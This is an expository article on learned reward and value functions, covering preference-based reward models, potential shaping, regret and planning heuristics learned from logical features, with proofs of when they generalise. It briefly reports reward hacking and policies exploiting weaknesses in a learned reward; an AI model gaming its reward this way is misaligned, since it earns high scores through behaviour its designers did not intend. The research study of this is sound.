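# Interpretable learned reward and value functions, and guarantees for unseen tasks

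## Rewards, values, features and kinds of guarantee

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Automated planning is an older field in which a planner starts from an exact description of a task and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Both depend on scoring functions. A reward function scores what the agent does at each step, and a value function scores a situation by what can still follow from it. Engineers can write these functions by hand, or a program can learn them from examples, such as recordings of an expert at work, human judgements about which of two answers is better, or small practice tasks.

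A learned function is interpretable to the extent that a person can understand what it measures and how it combines those measurements into a score. Researchers want interpretability partly so that someone can check the function before anyone relies on it. They also want to know whether the function will still work on tasks absent from its training data. The evidence for this ranges from a mathematical proof to a percentage score on a test set.

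### States, policies and values

The standard setting is the Markov decision process, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, build from a handful of parts. A *state* s describes the situation at one moment, for instance the position of every piece on a board. An *action* a is something the agent can do there. The *dynamics* give the probability of each next state s′ once the agent takes action a in state s. A *policy* π is a rule that picks an action in each state, possibly at random. The *reward function* R gives a number to each transition (s, a, s′), though many authors leave out s′ and write R(s, a). Adding up the rewards along a path, with later ones counting for less, gives the *return*:

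$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes two steps from now counts for 8.1.

The *value function* V(s) of a policy is the expected return from following the policy from state s onwards. Averaging it over the possible start states gives J(π), the policy's overall score, and a policy with the highest J is optimal. The value of a state depends on the reward, the policy and the dynamics. For example, if the floor becomes slippery, the values change even though the reward function stays the same.

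In language-model training, the state is usually a prompt x, the action is a whole response y, and a reward model r(x, y) scores the pair. Training can also use a value function. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reward model gives one score to a finished response, while a value function, whose training targets shift as the policy changes, estimates the remaining return at each token (a word or piece of a word).

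Planning uses costs instead of rewards. A planning *domain* fixes the predicates and actions, and an *instance* adds particular objects, a start state and a goal. *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2022) describes the classical setting, in which a plan's cost is its length. A value function here, which planners call a heuristic, estimates the remaining cost, so lower is better. The greedy policy moves to the state with the lowest value among those reachable in one action.

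### Features and weights

A feature is a measurable property of a state or a response. The simplest way to build a value function out of features is a weighted sum:

$$V(s) = w_1\varphi_1(s) + w_2\varphi_2(s) + \dots + w_k\varphi_k(s)$$

The same form works for rewards. Ståhlberg and colleagues give an example from Blocks, a domain in which a gripper moves blocks between towers and a table. The goal is to clear everything off a block x and end with an empty gripper. Let n be the number of blocks above x, and let H be 1 while the gripper holds a block and 0 otherwise. A greedy policy can then reach the goal by lowering V = 2n + H at each step. With three blocks above x and an empty gripper, V is 6. Lifting the top block lowers V to 5, since n is now 2 and H is 1. Putting that block on the table lowers V to 4, but putting it back on the tower returns V to 6. The greedy policy therefore puts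 the block anywhere except back on that tower, whatever the tower's height.

Learning such a function can mean choosing the weights, the features, or both. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng learn only the weights. Their example is driving, where a person may know what matters but find it hard to say exactly how to trade one thing off against another. Planning rules such as "with an empty gripper, take an action that lowers n" have no weights, so learning them means finding the feature n. Programs that learn value functions from logical features, which a grammar generates from the domain's predicates, choose the features and fit the weights at the same time. A neural network also learns both, but it creates its own features, and nobody supplies a definition of them.

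A reward model can be a weighted sum and still be hard to interpret. The usual language-model reward model is built by attaching a small linear layer to a language model's final hidden state, the long list of numbers that represents the text. The layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers and outputs it as a single score. The weights are easy to print, but most of the difficulty of interpreting the model lies in working out what each hidden number measures.

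### Learning from demonstrations and from comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from demonstrations. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that a large set of reward functions makes the same observed behaviour optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward of zero everywhere is the extreme case, because it makes every policy optimal and so fits any demonstration. To address this, they looked for a reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from worse ones. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a later and popular alternative, treats the expert as noisy. The probability of a demonstrated path is proportional to exp(R), where R is the total reward along the path (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). One more unit of reward makes a path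 about 2.7 times as likely.

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm may never find the expert's reward function, but it produces a policy whose performance under that unknown reward is close to the expert's. This guarantee applies only if the true reward is a weighted sum of the known features, so it does not cover cases where the expert also cares about something the feature list omits.

The other common source is *pairwise preferences*. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and asked which was better. They trained neural networks to represent the reward, whereas related earlier work had assumed rewards were linear in hand-coded features. Their experiments covered Atari games and simulated robots, and each used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

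To get from choices to scores they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For two items with scores r₁ and r₂ it sets

$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose a reward model gives one response a score of 2 and another a score of 1. It then predicts that a person will choose the first response with probability 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, while a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The loss on one comparison is −log of the probability predicted for the person's choice. With a difference of 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chose the first response and about 1.31 if they chose the second.

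Preference data cannot fully determine the scores, because only differences between scores affect the predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding the same amount to every score for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A response that scores 5 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 3 on another. The same text treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process, and practice supports this. Christiano and colleagues had to allow a 10% chance of a random answer, because human raters make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. With that correction, the predicted probability cannot exceed 95%.

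Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, so its exact scores matter less. A correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several responses, but not for comparing policies that choose responses at random. For example, if three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 3, a policy that always gives the middle one earns 1, and a policy that gives each of the other two half the time earns 1.5 on average. Learned rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5 rank the responses correctly, but they make the second policy look worse than the first because its average falls to 0.75.

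### Potential shaping and regret

Several reward functions can fit the same data equally well, even with unlimited data. Skalse and colleagues point out that this is harmless as long as all of them lead to the same result in the intended use. *Potential shaping* is the best-known harmless difference. Choose any function Φ of the state that is zero at terminal states, and set

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

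Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step does not change which policy is best. When the discounted rewards are summed along a path, each γΦ(s′) cancels against the next step's −Φ(s), leaving only −Φ of the start state, so all policies that start in the same place gain or lose the same amount. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves this and a converse: without further knowledge of the process, any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling by a positive constant, can make the policy that is best under the new reward worse under the original one. The cancellation requires the actual next state. A reward that depends only on states and actions can include a shaping term averaged over next states under one set of dynamics, but that term no longer cancels under new dynamics.

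For differences that do matter, the usual measure is *regret*. Let R be the true reward, R̂ the learned one, and π\* the policy that is best for the reward in its subscript. Then

$$\text{regret} = J_R(\pi^*_{R}) - J_R(\pi^*_{\hat R})$$

where both terms use the true reward. Adam Gleave and colleagues use this form in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). Suppose an agent has two routes, truly worth 10 and 7. A learned reward that puts them at 5 and 6 leads to the wrong route and a regret of 3. A learned reward that puts them at 500 and 400 is wildly off in every number and has no regret. Where several policies tie for best under R̂, the cautious choice is to count the worst of them, and then the all-zero reward that fits every demonstration has the largest regret possible.

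*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) widens the definition to include any change from one policy to another that scores at least as high under the learned reward. This covers training that stops before reaching the optimum, as real training does.

### Four meanings of "beyond the training tasks"

Saying that a learned function generalises can mean that it works on *new instances* of the same domain. Ståhlberg and colleagues train on small planning problems and test on larger ones, which have more objects and a different state space but follow the same rules. A feature such as "number of blocks above x" is defined for any number of blocks, so a value function that uses it may carry over to the larger problems.

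"Unseen task" can refer to *new dynamics*, where the states and actions are the same but the actions lead to different states. For example, a robot has a damaged leg, or a wall now blocks a corridor that used to be open. Here the hope is to keep the reward and relearn the policy.

For language models, an unseen task mostly means *new people or inputs*. The reward model is given unfamiliar kinds of prompts, or serves users whose judgements differ from the annotators'. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that the rejected response in a training pair may come from the current policy, an earlier checkpoint, an adversarial generator or a human writer, and that this choice determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

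Finally, *optimised inputs* are those a policy produces after training against the learned reward. Training pushes the policy towards inputs that score highly, including ones the learned reward scores wrongly, so these inputs are not a random sample. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues kept collecting human comparisons during training, and they report that this prevented the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward.

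Success in one of these senses is weak evidence for success in the others. For example, the function V = 2n + H works for every tower, but we should not expect it to work with a gripper that drops half of what it lifts.

### Proofs, bounds and test scores

The strongest evidence is a proof that covers every case in a stated class. Such a proof exists for V = 2n + H. If the gripper holds a block, putting it on the table lowers V by 1. If the gripper is empty and n is above zero, lifting the top block lowers 2n by 2 and raises H by 1, so V also falls by 1. The greedy policy therefore lowers V by at least 1 at every step before the goal. Since V is a whole number that reaches zero only at the goal, the policy gets there from any start state, with any number of blocks. The proof assumes that the domain description is accurate, which may not be true of a real gripper.

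A bound that holds with a stated probability is weaker. Suppose a reward model agrees with the human choice on 900 of 1,000 comparisons left out of its training. If those comparisons are independent random draws from one fixed distribution, Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance, gives at least 86% accuracy on that distribution with 95% confidence. Statistical theory also covers how fast a learned reward approaches the truth as data accumulate. For example, Sun and Shen derive a convergence rate for neural Bradley–Terry models. Such results also need assumptions about where the data come from.

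Without the assumption about random draws, the 90% is a test score that covers only the cases in the test. Skalse and colleagues argue in *STARC* that a test set can only establish accuracy on one data distribution, and that optimising the reward necessarily shifts the distribution. Training a policy and measuring its true performance is a more direct test, but it is expensive, and a bad result doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. Skalse and colleagues add that nobody knows when a typical reward-learning method will, with high probability, produce a reward that is safe to optimise.

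### Readability and guarantees are separate

A reward function can be easy to understand and still be unsafe. In the walker task, a standard benchmark in which a simulated body learns to walk, the hand-designed reward combines a term for survival, a term for forward movement and a penalty for control effort. Each term is simple, but no theorem guarantees that the motion with the highest total will look like walking. Yu and colleagues warn that a badly crafted reward of this kind can lead to reward hacking, where a policy earns a high score through behaviour the designer did not intend.

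Potential shaping, by contrast, has a guarantee whose proof doesn't require anyone to understand the potential function Φ. Even if Φ is an uninterpretable neural network with a billion weights, by the theorem of Ng and colleagues, adding the shaping term to a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, provided Φ is set to zero at terminal states. The guarantee is modest, because a bad reward stays just as bad after shaping.

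Readability can still make a proof much easier to find. The argument for V = 2n + H works because it follows from the definitions of n and H that lifting the top block lowers n by exactly one. A graph neural network, like those Ståhlberg and colleagues train, might output the same values on every tower anyone tests, but this short argument would not apply to it.

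## Value functions learned from logical features

The value function V = 2n + H relies on a feature that a person had to think of, the number of blocks above x. Planning researchers have automated the search for such features. Their programs combine a domain's predicates into hundreds or thousands of candidate features, then search for a few features and weights that lead a greedy policy to the goal. *Generalized Potential Heuristics for Classical Planning* (Francès, Corrêa and colleagues, 2019) applies this method to weighted-sum value functions, using about ten small training instances per domain.

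### From predicates to features

A predicate is a property or relation that holds or fails in each state. In Blocks, clear(x) means that nothing sits on block x, and on(x, y) means that x sits directly on y. A *description logic* is a restricted form of first-order logic for building new properties from existing ones. Its *concepts* denote sets of objects, and its *roles* denote sets of ordered pairs of objects. One-place predicates such as clear are the simplest concepts, and two-place predicates such as on are the simplest roles.

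Each predicate that appears in the goal also has a goal version, written here with a subscript g. Its members come from the goal description and never change. If the goal is to clear block A, clear_g contains only A in every state.

Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, give the expression for "the blocks above A", which is ∃on⁺.clear_g. Suppose D sits on C, C on B, and B on A. The expression then works out as follows:

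1. The role on contains the pairs (D, C), (C, B) and (B, A).
2. The role on⁺, its transitive closure, follows chains of any length, so it also contains (D, B), (D, A) and (C, A).
3. The concept ∃on⁺.clear_g collects every object that on⁺ links to some member of clear_g. These are B, C and D.

Counting the members gives n = 3. When the gripper lifts D, every pair that starts with D disappears and the count drops to 2. The expression doesn't name any block, since A enters only through the goal, so it has a value in every instance with a goal of this form.

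The main building rules of the grammar that Francès and colleagues use are these, with ⊤ standing for the set of all objects:

| Expression | What it picks out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ¬C | objects that are not in C | ¬tightened: with nuts, the loose ones |
| C ⊓ D, C ⊔ D | objects in both, objects in either | place ⊓ ¬visited: places not yet visited |
| ∃R.C | objects that R links to at least one member of C | ∃carry.⊤: balls that a robot is carrying |
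| ∀R.C | objects that R links only to members of C | ∀origin⁻¹.boarded: floors whose passengers have all boarded |
| R = R′ | objects with the same links under R and R′ | at = at_g: packages at their destination |
| R⁻¹, R⁺, R ∘ R′ | R reversed, chains of R, R followed by R′ | in ∘ at: a package paired with its vehicle's location |

Concepts are converted to numbers in two ways. A *cardinality feature* |C| counts the members of C. A *distance feature* dist(C, R, C′) gives the smallest number of R-steps from a member of C to a member of C′. In VisitAll, where a robot must visit every place on a map, dist(at-robot, connected, place ⊓ ¬visited) is the distance from the robot to the nearest unvisited place. The distance is set to zero by convention when no path exists, so a zero can mean either that the target has been reached or that it is unreachable.

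Each expression has a complexity K, the size of its syntax tree. Each predicate and operator adds 1 to K, so on⁺ has complexity 2 and ∃on⁺.clear_g has complexity 4. The program generates every feature up to a chosen complexity. Many are duplicates, so Bonet and Geffner discard any feature that matches a simpler one on all the training data.

### Descending and avoiding dead ends

A *generalized potential heuristic* h is a weighted sum of such features, where w(f) is the weight of feature f. Earlier potential heuristics used features such as "block 3 is on block 7 and block 5 is clear", and their weights applied to only one instance. The generalized version uses one set of weights for the whole domain.

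Most choices of weights produce useless heuristics, so Francès and colleagues look for heuristics that meet two conditions, which they adapt from earlier work by Jendrik Seipp and others. A state is *solvable* if some sequence of actions leads from it to a goal, and *alive* if it is also reachable from the start state and is not itself a goal.

- The heuristic is *descending* if every alive state s has a successor s′ with h(s′) + 1 ≤ h(s).
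- It is *dead-end avoiding* if, for every alive state s, every successor s′ with h(s′) < h(s) is solvable.

The second condition matters in Spanner, where an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picks up spanners that each work only once, and tightens nuts at a gate. If the agent walks past a spanner it needs, the task becomes unsolvable. One hand-written heuristic adds up the number of spanners not yet picked up, the number of loose nuts, the distance to the gate, and twice the number of spanners left behind. Picking up a spanner lowers the total by 1. Walking on without it lowers the distance by 1 but adds 2 for the spanner left behind, so the total rises by 1 and a greedy policy never makes that move.

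The two conditions together guarantee that greedy search succeeds. Suppose the start state is alive. Because h is descending, some successor has a value at least 1 lower. The greedy policy moves to the successor with the lowest value, so h falls by at least 1. Because h is dead-end avoiding, this successor is solvable. It is therefore either a goal or another alive state, to which the same argument applies.

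The descent cannot go on for long. With N objects, every feature lies between 0 and N, so h cannot fall by more than N times the sum of the absolute weights. Each step uses up at least 1, which gives

$$\text{number of steps} \le N \sum_f |w(f)|$$

The weights stay the same across the domain, so the bound grows linearly with the number of objects. For V = 2n + H, the bound is 3N steps. When weights can be fractions, the argument requires V to drop by at least 1 at each step, because otherwise the drops could keep shrinking.

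### Finding the weights with a mixed integer program

A mixed integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. To set one up, the method explores every reachable state of a few small training instances and labels each state as alive, goal or unsolvable. It then creates one whole-number variable w_f for every candidate feature f. The program is

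$$\min_w \sum_{f} [w_f \neq 0]\; K(f)$$

subject to

$$\bigvee_{s' \in \text{succ}(s)} h(s') + 1 \le h(s) \quad \text{for every alive state } s$$

$$h(s') \ge h(s) \quad \text{for every move from an alive } s \text{ to an unsolvable } s'$$

The bracket in the objective equals 1 if the feature has a non-zero weight and 0 otherwise, so the solver minimises the total complexity of the features it uses, regardless of the size of their weights. Francès and colleagues minimise complexity because they expect simpler features to generalise better. The constraints apply the two conditions above to the training states. For any given state, the feature values are known numbers, so h(s) is linear in the weights. The symbol ∨ means "or", so at least one successor must have a lower value. Solvers select which one using on–off variables that activate individual inequalities.

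A hand calculation for clearing block x shows what the constraints do. Take n and H as the only candidate features, and suppose the solver relies on the obvious moves. With k blocks above x and an empty gripper, lifting the top block must lower h by at least 1:

$$w_n (k-1) + w_H + 1 \le w_n k$$

This simplifies to w_H + 1 ≤ w_n. Putting a held block on the table must also lower h by at least 1, so w_H ≥ 1. The smallest solution is w_H = 1 and w_n = 2, which gives V = 2n + H. The height k cancels out, so a tower of three blocks imposes the same constraints as a tower of a thousand, which is why small training instances can be enough. The solution isn't unique, since 5n + 3H also satisfies both inequalities and has the same complexity. Francès and colleagues likewise report that their program can return different heuristics of equal complexity for one domain.

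Using every training state makes the program large, and many states add nothing new. The method therefore starts with 100 random states and their successors, plus the states along one optimal plan. It solves this smaller program and tests the resulting heuristic on all the training states. If the heuristic violates either condition in any of them, the method adds some of the offending states and solves the program again. The loop must end, because in the worst case it adds every training state. If the program has no solution, no heuristic built from the current features meets the conditions, and the remedy is to allow more complex features.

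The same idea can repair a heuristic that fails on a new instance, where greedy search gets stuck in a state with no successor of lower heuristic value. If the instance is solvable, either an earlier step led into a dead end or the final state should have had a lower-valued successor. The states of the new instance are unlabelled, so the repair adds a constraint that at least one of these faults must be removed, and the solver chooses which.

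### Results in four domains

Francès and colleagues tested the method on Spanner, VisitAll and two transport domains, Gripper and Miconic. In Gripper, robots carry balls to a target room, and they extended the standard version to allow any number of robots, grippers and rooms. In Miconic, a lift collects passengers and takes them to their floors. Each training instance had at most 15,000 reachable states. The complexity limit was 8 for count features and 5 for distance features.

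| Domain | Training instances | Candidate features | Features kept | Total complexity | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 8 | 469 | 5 | 18 | 8 hours |
| Miconic | 12 | 2,105 | 4 | 14 | 32 minutes |
| Spanner | 11 | 904 | 5 | 20 | 178 seconds |
| VisitAll | 9 | 330 | 3 | 8 | 87 seconds |

The loop needed at most three rounds in every domain. Pool size is a poor guide to run time, since Gripper had the second-smallest pool and took by far the longest. Solving the integer program took almost all of Gripper's run time, and the authors did not find out why. For Gripper, Miconic and Spanner, a person can prove that the learned heuristic works on every instance, while the VisitAll heuristic works only on maps up to a certain diameter.

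The heuristic learned for Miconic is short enough to read in full:

$$h = -3\,|\text{boarded}| - 5\,|\text{served}| + 2\,|(\forall \text{origin}^{-1}.\text{boarded}) \sqcap \text{lift-at}| + |(\forall \text{destin}^{-1}.\text{served}) \sqcap \text{lift-at}|$$

Lower heuristic values are better, so a negative weight acts as a reward. The term −3|boarded| lowers the heuristic by 3 for each passenger on board, and −5|served| lowers it by 5 for each delivered passenger. When a passenger gets off at the right floor, the first term rises by 3 and the second falls by 5, so the heuristic drops by 2.

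The other two terms concern only the floor where the lift is. The term with weight 2 penalizes staying at a floor once everyone who starts there is on board. The last term adds 1 for staying at a floor once everyone who wants to go there has arrived. The penalty also applies at floors where nobody starts, because its condition is trivially true there.

Consider a three-storey building with one passenger, who wants to go from floor 1 to floor 2. The lift starts at floor 2.

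| State | boarded | served | Pick-ups finished here | Deliveries finished here | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift at floor 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Lift moves to floor 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger boards | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lift moves to floor 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Passenger gets off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Moving to floor 3 would raise h to 3 at the start, because the lift has no passenger to pick up or drop off there, but would leave h at 0 after the passenger boards. The greedy policy therefore takes the four actions in the table.

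The weights can also be read as trade-offs. Boarding the last passenger at a floor incurs the penalty of 2, so the reward for boarding has to be at least 3. Delivering the last passenger for a floor loses the boarding reward of 3 and incurs a new penalty of 1, so the reward for serving has to be at least 5. Both rewards equal these minimums.

Francès and colleagues had expected a different heuristic, one that sorts passengers into categories and gives each category its own weight. In their experiments, learned heuristics were often simpler overall than their hand-written ones, but sometimes less obvious to a reader. They note that nobody knows how to optimise for interpretability directly, though minimising complexity seems to help.

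### What these features leave out

The most immediate limit is the number of candidate features. Blocksworld is the full version of the Blocks domain, where the goal can be any arrangement of towers. A good heuristic for it needs to know which blocks are *well-placed*, meaning that the block and everything below it are already in their goal positions. In the grammar of Francès and colleagues, this concept has complexity 43, and the concept for a held block whose target is ready has complexity 49. Blocksworld has about 2 million features below that bound, while their experiments used between a few hundred and two thousand. They found no way to run the program at that scale. With the same training instances, a larger pool of features also gives the solver more ways to overfit.

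The complexity of a concept depends on how the domain is written. In *Learning General Policies from Small Examples Without Supervision*, Francès, Bonet and Geffner (2021) learned a policy for Blocksworld from a pool of 1,896 features with complexity at most 8. In their version, blocks move in a single action without a gripper, and every block has a target. Their policy also needs no weights, because it consists of rules about which features should increase or decrease. Because of these differences, their result does not contradict the estimate of 2 million.

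The domain description also determines which facts the features can capture. The usual description of Gripper assumes a single robot, so it has no predicate for which robot a gripper belongs to. When there are several robots, no feature can therefore express "balls carried by a robot that is in the target room". The paper adds the missing relation in an extended version of the domain.

The step bound also limits which domains these heuristics can cover. A heuristic that meets both conditions on every instance produces plans at most linear in the number of objects, so none exists for a domain that needs longer plans. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes 2ᵐ − 1 moves with m discs, so no choice of features can produce such a heuristic for it. Richer features can relax the limit. Francès and colleagues suggest multiplying two counts, which lets heuristic values grow with the square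 of the number of objects.

The logic itself cannot express some properties. Most description logics fall within *two-variable counting logic*, or C₂, which is first-order logic with only two variable names, x and y, plus quantifiers such as "there are at least three objects such that". Because the names can be reused, C₂ can express more than it might seem to. For example, "x is within k steps of a target" means that some neighbour y of x is within k − 1 steps of a target. The definition for y can use the name x again, so each stage involves only two objects.

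Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2021), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, describe a case where two variables are too few. Several robot vacuum cleaners have to clean one spot, and each robot r has its own map, given by a three-place predicate adjacent(r, x, y). The distance from x to the spot now depends on the robot:

$$P_k(r, x) = \exists y\, \big(\text{adjacent}(r, x, y) \wedge P_{k-1}(r, y)\big)$$

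The formula has to keep track of r, x and y at once, so it needs three variables. Standard graph neural networks have the same limit. In a test of this prediction, a network solved 1 of 20 problems optimally when the robots had separate maps and all 20 when they shared one. Capping the number of robots at five, still with separate maps, raised the score only to 4, which indicates that the difficulty comes from the separate maps and not the number of robots.

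### Selecting features from larger pools

In the 2021 work, a solver for weighted Max-SAT, a type of logical optimisation problem, simultaneously selected the features and the moves the policy should allow. If the pool contains features for a policy that solves the training instances, this method finds them. But it must explore every state of those instances, and its pools had fewer than 2,000 features.

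Bonet and Geffner separate the two decisions. An ordinary planner solves a training instance, and every step of its plan counts as a good move. The remaining problem is to choose features that explain the good moves and exclude the bad ones. They treat this as a *hitting set problem*: given a list of sets, find a cheap collection of items that includes at least one item from each set. Here the items are features, the cost of a feature is its complexity, and the list contains a set for each of these requirements:

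- For each good move, some chosen feature must change. The set contains all the features that change during that move.
- For each pair of a good and a bad move, some chosen feature must change differently in the two.
- For each pair of a goal and a non-goal state, some chosen feature must be zero in one and positive in the other.

A greedy algorithm picks the feature that covers the most remaining sets for its cost, and repeats until it has covered them all.

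The resulting policy consists of rules, without weights. For clearing block A, the rules are to pick up a block above A when the gripper is empty, which lowers n, and to put down a held block, which leaves n unchanged. A policy that follows a weighted heuristic cannot loop because h always falls, but a rule-based policy needs a separate argument to show that it cannot loop. Bonet and Geffner build this argument into feature selection. No rule raises n, so n can change only finitely often. The rules that leave n unchanged can only switch H from true to false, so H can also change only finitely often. The algorithm accepts a feature only if a chain of such arguments shows that it must eventually stop changing.

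An outer loop then runs the policy on the training instances. If the policy reaches a state that no rule covers, the planner supplies a good move for that state. If it reaches a dead end, the last move is added to the list of bad moves. The method therefore examines only states that come up during this process. It examined 129 states for Blocksworld with ten blocks, whose instances have millions of reachable states.

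The three approaches can be compared by the size of the pool and the number of features they kept:

| Domain | Integer program (2019) | Max-SAT (2021) | Hitting set (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 469, kept 5 | 835, kept 3 | 6,154, kept 3 |
| Miconic | 2,105, kept 4 | 1,073, kept 4 | 107,785, kept 4 |
| Spanner | 904, kept 5 | 764, kept 3 | 13,679, kept 3 |
| VisitAll | 330, kept 3 | 188, kept 2 | 146,085, kept 2 |
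| Blocksworld | not attempted | 1,896, kept 3 | 100,897, kept 7 |

The largest pool that led to a policy had 262,509 features, for a one-truck version of a parcel-delivery domain. On Gripper, the newer method took 8 seconds, compared with 8 hours for the integer program. The newer method had a somewhat easier task, because it ran on the standard single-robot version and did not have to find numerical weights. The policies use only a handful of features, so they remain readable even when the pool has a hundred thousand candidates.

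The method gains speed by giving up completeness, so its outer loop can fail to find a policy even when the pool contains the features for one. It found policies for 20 of 34 domains, and in 14 of those it generalised from a single plan. Some of the policies look fragile. The policy for a small version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, needed 50 rules to cover eight instances, and the authors call it highly overfit. The policy for Childsnack, a sandwich-making domain, solved 41.7% of the larger test instances. The Blocksworld policy solved all 30 of its larger tests, which had 20 to 45 blocks, but needed a small amount of search at some steps.

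The method ran out of time on three of the 14 unsolved domains. In the other 11, the planner made a good move that changed no feature in the pool, so no choice of features from the pool could have explained that move. Bonet and Geffner believe that raising the complexity limit would not fix most of these cases, because two-variable counting logic cannot express the necessary features. They call for richer grammars for generating features, and they developed their faster selection method partly to handle the larger pools that such grammars would produce.

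### Replacing the grammar with programs

In *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (2026) drop the grammar and ask a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write the heuristic for a domain as a Python program, which can compute any function of the state. They also relax the descent condition. A *direct* heuristic needs a successor with a lower value only in states that greedy search can reach by always moving to lower values.

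A checker follows the downward paths in each training task. If it finds a state with no lower successor, it stops and sends that state back to the language model, with the heuristic values of the state and its successors. In one Blocksworld counterexample, two blocks needed to swap places. The program counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gave 4. Lifting either block took off 1 but added a penalty of 2 because the other block was in the way, so both successors scored 5. The repaired program accounts for the two blocks obstructing each other before either has moved, so the original state scores 6 and lifting a block lowers the value to 5.

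The method was tested on ten domains from a 2023 planning competition, with test tasks generally much larger than the training tasks. The language model needed an average of 3.4 attempts per run. Greedy descent with the resulting heuristics solved 623.3 of 900 test tasks, averaged over three runs. The best earlier method for generating heuristics with a language model solved 573, using a search that can backtrack. When the counterexamples were replaced with feedback on which task the heuristic had failed to solve, greedy descent solved only 412.3, which suggests that the counterexamples were responsible for the better result.

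Only one of the 2,700 test runs ended in a state that had no successor with a lower heuristic value. Pereira and colleagues conclude that the heuristics are effectively direct on the new tasks. But about 830 runs didn't reach the goal, nearly all because they hit the time limit, and some of these might have reached such a state later. The check on the training tasks is also incomplete, because it accepts a heuristic if it finds no violation within 30 seconds. Pereira and colleagues state that passing the check guarantees nothing about unseen tasks, and that free-form Python is harder to interpret and verify than a fixed set of features. It remains open whether a grammar can include more of what these programs compute and still produce short formulas.

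Some domains may have no compact rule or heuristic that leads straight to the goal. *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* (2026) names Sokoban as a domain where learning a nearly perfect compact policy is hard or impossible. In such domains, a learned heuristic can still speed up a best-first search, which keeps a list of unexplored states and can back out of a dead end. If a task has finitely many states and a solution exists, the search eventually finds one whatever values the heuristic gives, though a poor heuristic makes it use more time and memory.

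## Proofs that cover every task in a domain

The methods that learn heuristics and policies come with theorems, but these cover only the training data. For the integer program that fits weighted sums, Francès and colleagues prove that any solution is descending and dead-end avoiding on the states in the program's input. Those states come from about ten small instances, while a domain such as Blocks has infinitely many. The theorem for the 2021 rule-learning method goes slightly further. Francès and colleagues show that the learned policy solves each training instance from any solvable state, not only from its usual start.

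Tests on larger instances add evidence, but they can cover only finitely many instances. Proving a result for the whole domain requires reasoning from the domain description. An action such as "lift a block" has the same preconditions and effects in every instance, so a person can sometimes work out how it changes a feature without knowing how many objects there are.

### Clearing a block under any tower

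The goal is again to have nothing on block A and an empty gripper. The value function is V = 2n + H, where n counts the blocks above A and H is 1 while the gripper holds a block. Every move in the domain is one of four kinds:

| Move | Change in n | Change in H | Change in V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block from above A | −1 | +1 | −2 + 1 = −1 |
| Lift any other block | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Put the held block somewhere not above A | 0 | −1 | −1 |
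| Put the held block above A | +1 | −1 | +2 − 1 = +1 |

The gripper can only lift a block that has nothing on top, so n never changes by more than one at a time. In every state except the goal, the gripper can make one of the two moves that lower V. If it is holding a block, it can put that block on the table, and if it is empty, it can lift the top block above A.

The gripper may be holding A itself, in which case n is zero although A is not clear. To handle this case, the rule-based policy of Francès and colleagues has an extra rule for putting A down. The value function needs no extra term, because V is 1 in such a state and putting A on the table brings it to 0.

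So the greedy policy reaches the goal in exactly 2n + H moves, which is 2,000 moves for a thousand blocks above A. No plan can be shorter, because no move in the table lowers V by more than 1. V is therefore the length of the shortest plan. The argument holds from any state and for any number of blocks, so it covers every instance and shows that the domain has no dead ends.

### A heuristic that fails in a longer corridor

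The hand-written heuristic for VisitAll is k times the number of unvisited places, plus the robot's distance to the nearest one. Francès and colleagues prove that it is descending on maps whose diameter, the largest distance between any two places, is at most k. If no neighbouring place is unvisited, a step towards the nearest unvisited place lowers the distance by 1. If a neighbouring place is unvisited, moving there lowers the first term by k and can raise the distance from 1 to at most k, so the total falls by at least 1.

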